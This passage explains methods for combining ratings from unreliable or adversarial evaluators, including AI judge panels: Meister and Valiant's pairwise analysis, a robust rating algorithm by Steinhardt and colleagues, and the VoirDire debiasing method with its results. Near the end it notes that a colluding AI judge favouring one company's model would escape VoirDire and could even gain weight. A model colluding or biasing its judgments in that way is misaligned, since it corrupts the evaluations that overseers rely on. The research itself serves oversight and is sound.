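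Labels can help even if no evaluator rates more than a few items. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies the case where each item is either good or bad and each evaluator rates r random items. Suppose r = 2 and the reliable 30% make no mistakes. Two items have four possible combinations of verdicts, and the correct combination receives at least 30% of the votes from evaluators who rated both. The four combinations can't all receive more than 25%, so at least one receives 25% or less and must be wrong. Applying this to every pair leaves a limited number of substantially different answers, and a fixed number of labels is enough to choose among them, however many items there are.

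In one of their examples, the votes on every pair show that the two items are either both good or both bad. So the items must be all good or all bad, and labeling one of them is enough to tell which.

If reliable evaluators are wrong at a rate p, recovery of nearly all the verdicts is possible when

β > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each evaluator gives ten ratings and the reliable ones make no errors, the truth can be recovered when as few as one evaluator in 1,023 is reliable. Below that threshold, the bad evaluators can make every combination of ratings equally common, which leaves no information in the votes. The number of evaluators must also grow roughly as n^r, where n is the number of items and r is the number of ratings per evaluator. For 1,000 items, this means about a million evaluators with two ratings each, and 10^30 with ten. No panel of AI judges could be that large, so the result only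 shows what is possible in principle.

### When most raters are adversarial

The method in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) needs far fewer raters. The paper's basic model has as many raters as items, and each rater gives about m random items a score from 0 to 1. A fraction β of the raters are reliable. The others can collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The overseer wants to find the best fraction θ of all the items, and rates m_0 items after everyone else has finished.

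Reliable raters can be strict or lenient, but if the overseer considers one item much better than another, they must score the better item higher on average. They must also make independent errors.

When β is below one half, the overseer's own ratings are essential, because the bad raters could imitate the reliable ones but shuffle the items, so that item 5 gets the ratings that item 12 deserves. The algorithm works as follows:

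1. It puts the ratings in a table with one row per rater and one column per item, and enters zero where there is no rating.
2. For each row, it selects up to θn items that the rater scored highly, while limiting the nuclear norm of the whole table of selections. This norm is the sum of the table's singular values, and a low value makes many rows resemble one another.
3. It compares each row of selections with the overseer's ratings and averages the best fraction β of the rows.
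4. It rounds this average at random to a definite set of θn items, and repeats the rounding if the set does noticeably worse on the overseer's ratings.

Step 2 is necessary because two raters seldom score the same items, so the algorithm can't compare the raters directly. The nuclear norm is a convex substitute for a matrix's rank, much as the sum of norms is a convex substitute for a count. The limit of θn items per row also prevents a spammer who gives top marks to half the items from outweighing an honest rater who gives them to only 10%.

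The reliable raters roughly agree, so their rows should form one large cluster. There can be at most 1/β separate clusters of that size, and the overseer's ratings identify the right one. With 99% probability, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the truly best ones if, for a large enough constant C,

m ≥ C/(θβ³ε⁴) and m_0 ≥ C ln(1/(θβε))/(θε²).

Neither number grows with the number of items. But for β = 0.3, θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 3.7 million scores per rater and 5,800 for the overseer, even without C. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number required from each rater can probably be reduced. The number required from the overseer is already close to the minimum when β is no larger than θ.

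This problem is easier for AI panels in one respect, because a judge can usually score every item. That makes step 2 unnecessary, and the overseer can compare whole groups of judges with the trusted labels. But AI judges often share errors, which violates the assumption that reliable raters err independently.

### Changing the text to expose a shared bias

In an earlier example, an invented citation made every evaluator overrate response 2 by one point, and their reports still agreed perfectly. Removing the citation and asking the evaluators again would expose the bias, because the scores would change even though the response's real quality had not.

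In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) turn this idea into a method for combining judges. They first prove that scores alone can't always separate quality from a shared bias. Suppose all the judges respond to two hidden factors, quality and length, which are independent and have the same normal distribution. Swapping the names of the two factors leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no number of scores can show which factor is quality.

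VoirDire, named after the questioning of potential jurors, therefore changes surface features while trying to keep quality fixed. It can swap the order of two responses, add formatting, or have a language model shorten the text. Automatic checks reject a rewrite that changes a number, for example, or replaces too many words. The method then has four steps:

1. The same judges score the original and the changed version. Their score changes for item i form a vector Δ_i with one entry per judge.
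2. The method averages the products Δ_i Δ_iᵀ to get a matrix G, which shows how strongly the judges respond to the changes and which of them respond together.
3. It replaces each item's vector of judge scores y with ỹ = y − aGy/g, where g is the largest eigenvalue of G and a is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It chooses weights w that maximise the variance of wᵀỹ across items, divided by wᵀGw + c‖w‖², where c is a positive constant. This favours combinations of judges that distinguish between items but respond little to the surface changes.

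Suppose three judges report 7, 7 and 4, and adding bold headings raises the first two scores by one point each without affecting the third. Then G has ones in the four positions that involve only the first two judges and zeros elsewhere, and g = 2. With a = 1, the adjusted scores are 0, 0 and 4. If the first two judges always give equal scores, the third judge receives all the weight and the result is 4 instead of the majority's 7.

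The calculation would be the same if the headings had improved the response. VoirDire would then have discarded two judges that were right to raise their scores.

### What VoirDire achieved

Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets with small open-weight judges of at most 14 billion parameters. Panels had 11 judges for numerical scores and 20 for yes-or-no verdicts and comparisons. The baselines were majority voting, averaging, inverse surprising popularity (which uses more detailed patterns of agreement), principal component analysis, and CARE, which tries to infer shared biases from the scores alone. The table compares VoirDire with the best of these baselines on some of the datasets.

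| Dataset | Measure | Best baseline | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | Mean absolute error | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness from 0 to 4 | Mean absolute error | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| RewardBench 2, pairs of responses | Accuracy | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, pairs of responses | Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Accuracy | 74.7% | 73.9% |

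Error fell by an average of 7.4% across the six numerical datasets. Yelp accounts for much of that average, since error fell by 26.8% there but by only 2.5% to 4.8% on the other five. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with the largest gain, 5.3 points, on RewardBench 2. On CivilComments, VoirDire did worse than CARE.

VoirDire also needs human labels to choose its surface changes and settings. The researchers set aside 10% of the items in each numerical dataset and 15% in the others for this purpose, and selected two to six kinds of change per dataset from 12 to 53 candidates. The main comparison doesn't include a method that uses the same labels to find the best judge, so it doesn't show whether interventions are the best use of them.

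A separate test measured how much decorative formatting or added references changed the panel's combined score on a 1-to-10 scale. Formatting moved the plain average by 0.51 points, CARE's score by 0.42 and VoirDire's by 0.30. References moved them by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.23, respectively. VoirDire reduced both biases but didn't remove them. Calibrating on other kinds of formatting kept 72% to 81% of the benefit against the original kind, so the overseer doesn't have to anticipate the exact form of a bias.

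Some errors stay the same under any surface change. If every judge treats the same false claim as true, shortening the text or swapping the responses won't reveal the mistake. These changes also won't reveal a colluding judge that always favours one company's model, whatever the wording. The weights may even give such a judge more influence, because its scores differ between items but not between versions of the same item.

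### What each approach costs and assumes

| Approach | Extra cost | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of candidates | No labels, but possibly many groups of evaluators to check | At least a known fraction of evaluators is reliable | Several answers, at least one of them close to the truth |
| Trusted labels | Two exact labels for three candidates, more if the labels are noisy | One candidate is close to the truth, and the labels are trustworthy | One answer |
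| VoirDire | On Yelp, 1,408 extra scores for the chosen changes, tests of the rejected ones, and about 500 labels | The changes affect the bias but not the quality | One answer with less of the tested biases |

The approaches also behave differently when no evaluator is reliable. A list then contains only wrong answers, with nothing to indicate this. Trusted labels can reveal that every candidate is wrong by contradicting them all, but they don't supply the missing answer. VoirDire can still improve the scores, but only if the shared error depends on something a rewrite can change.
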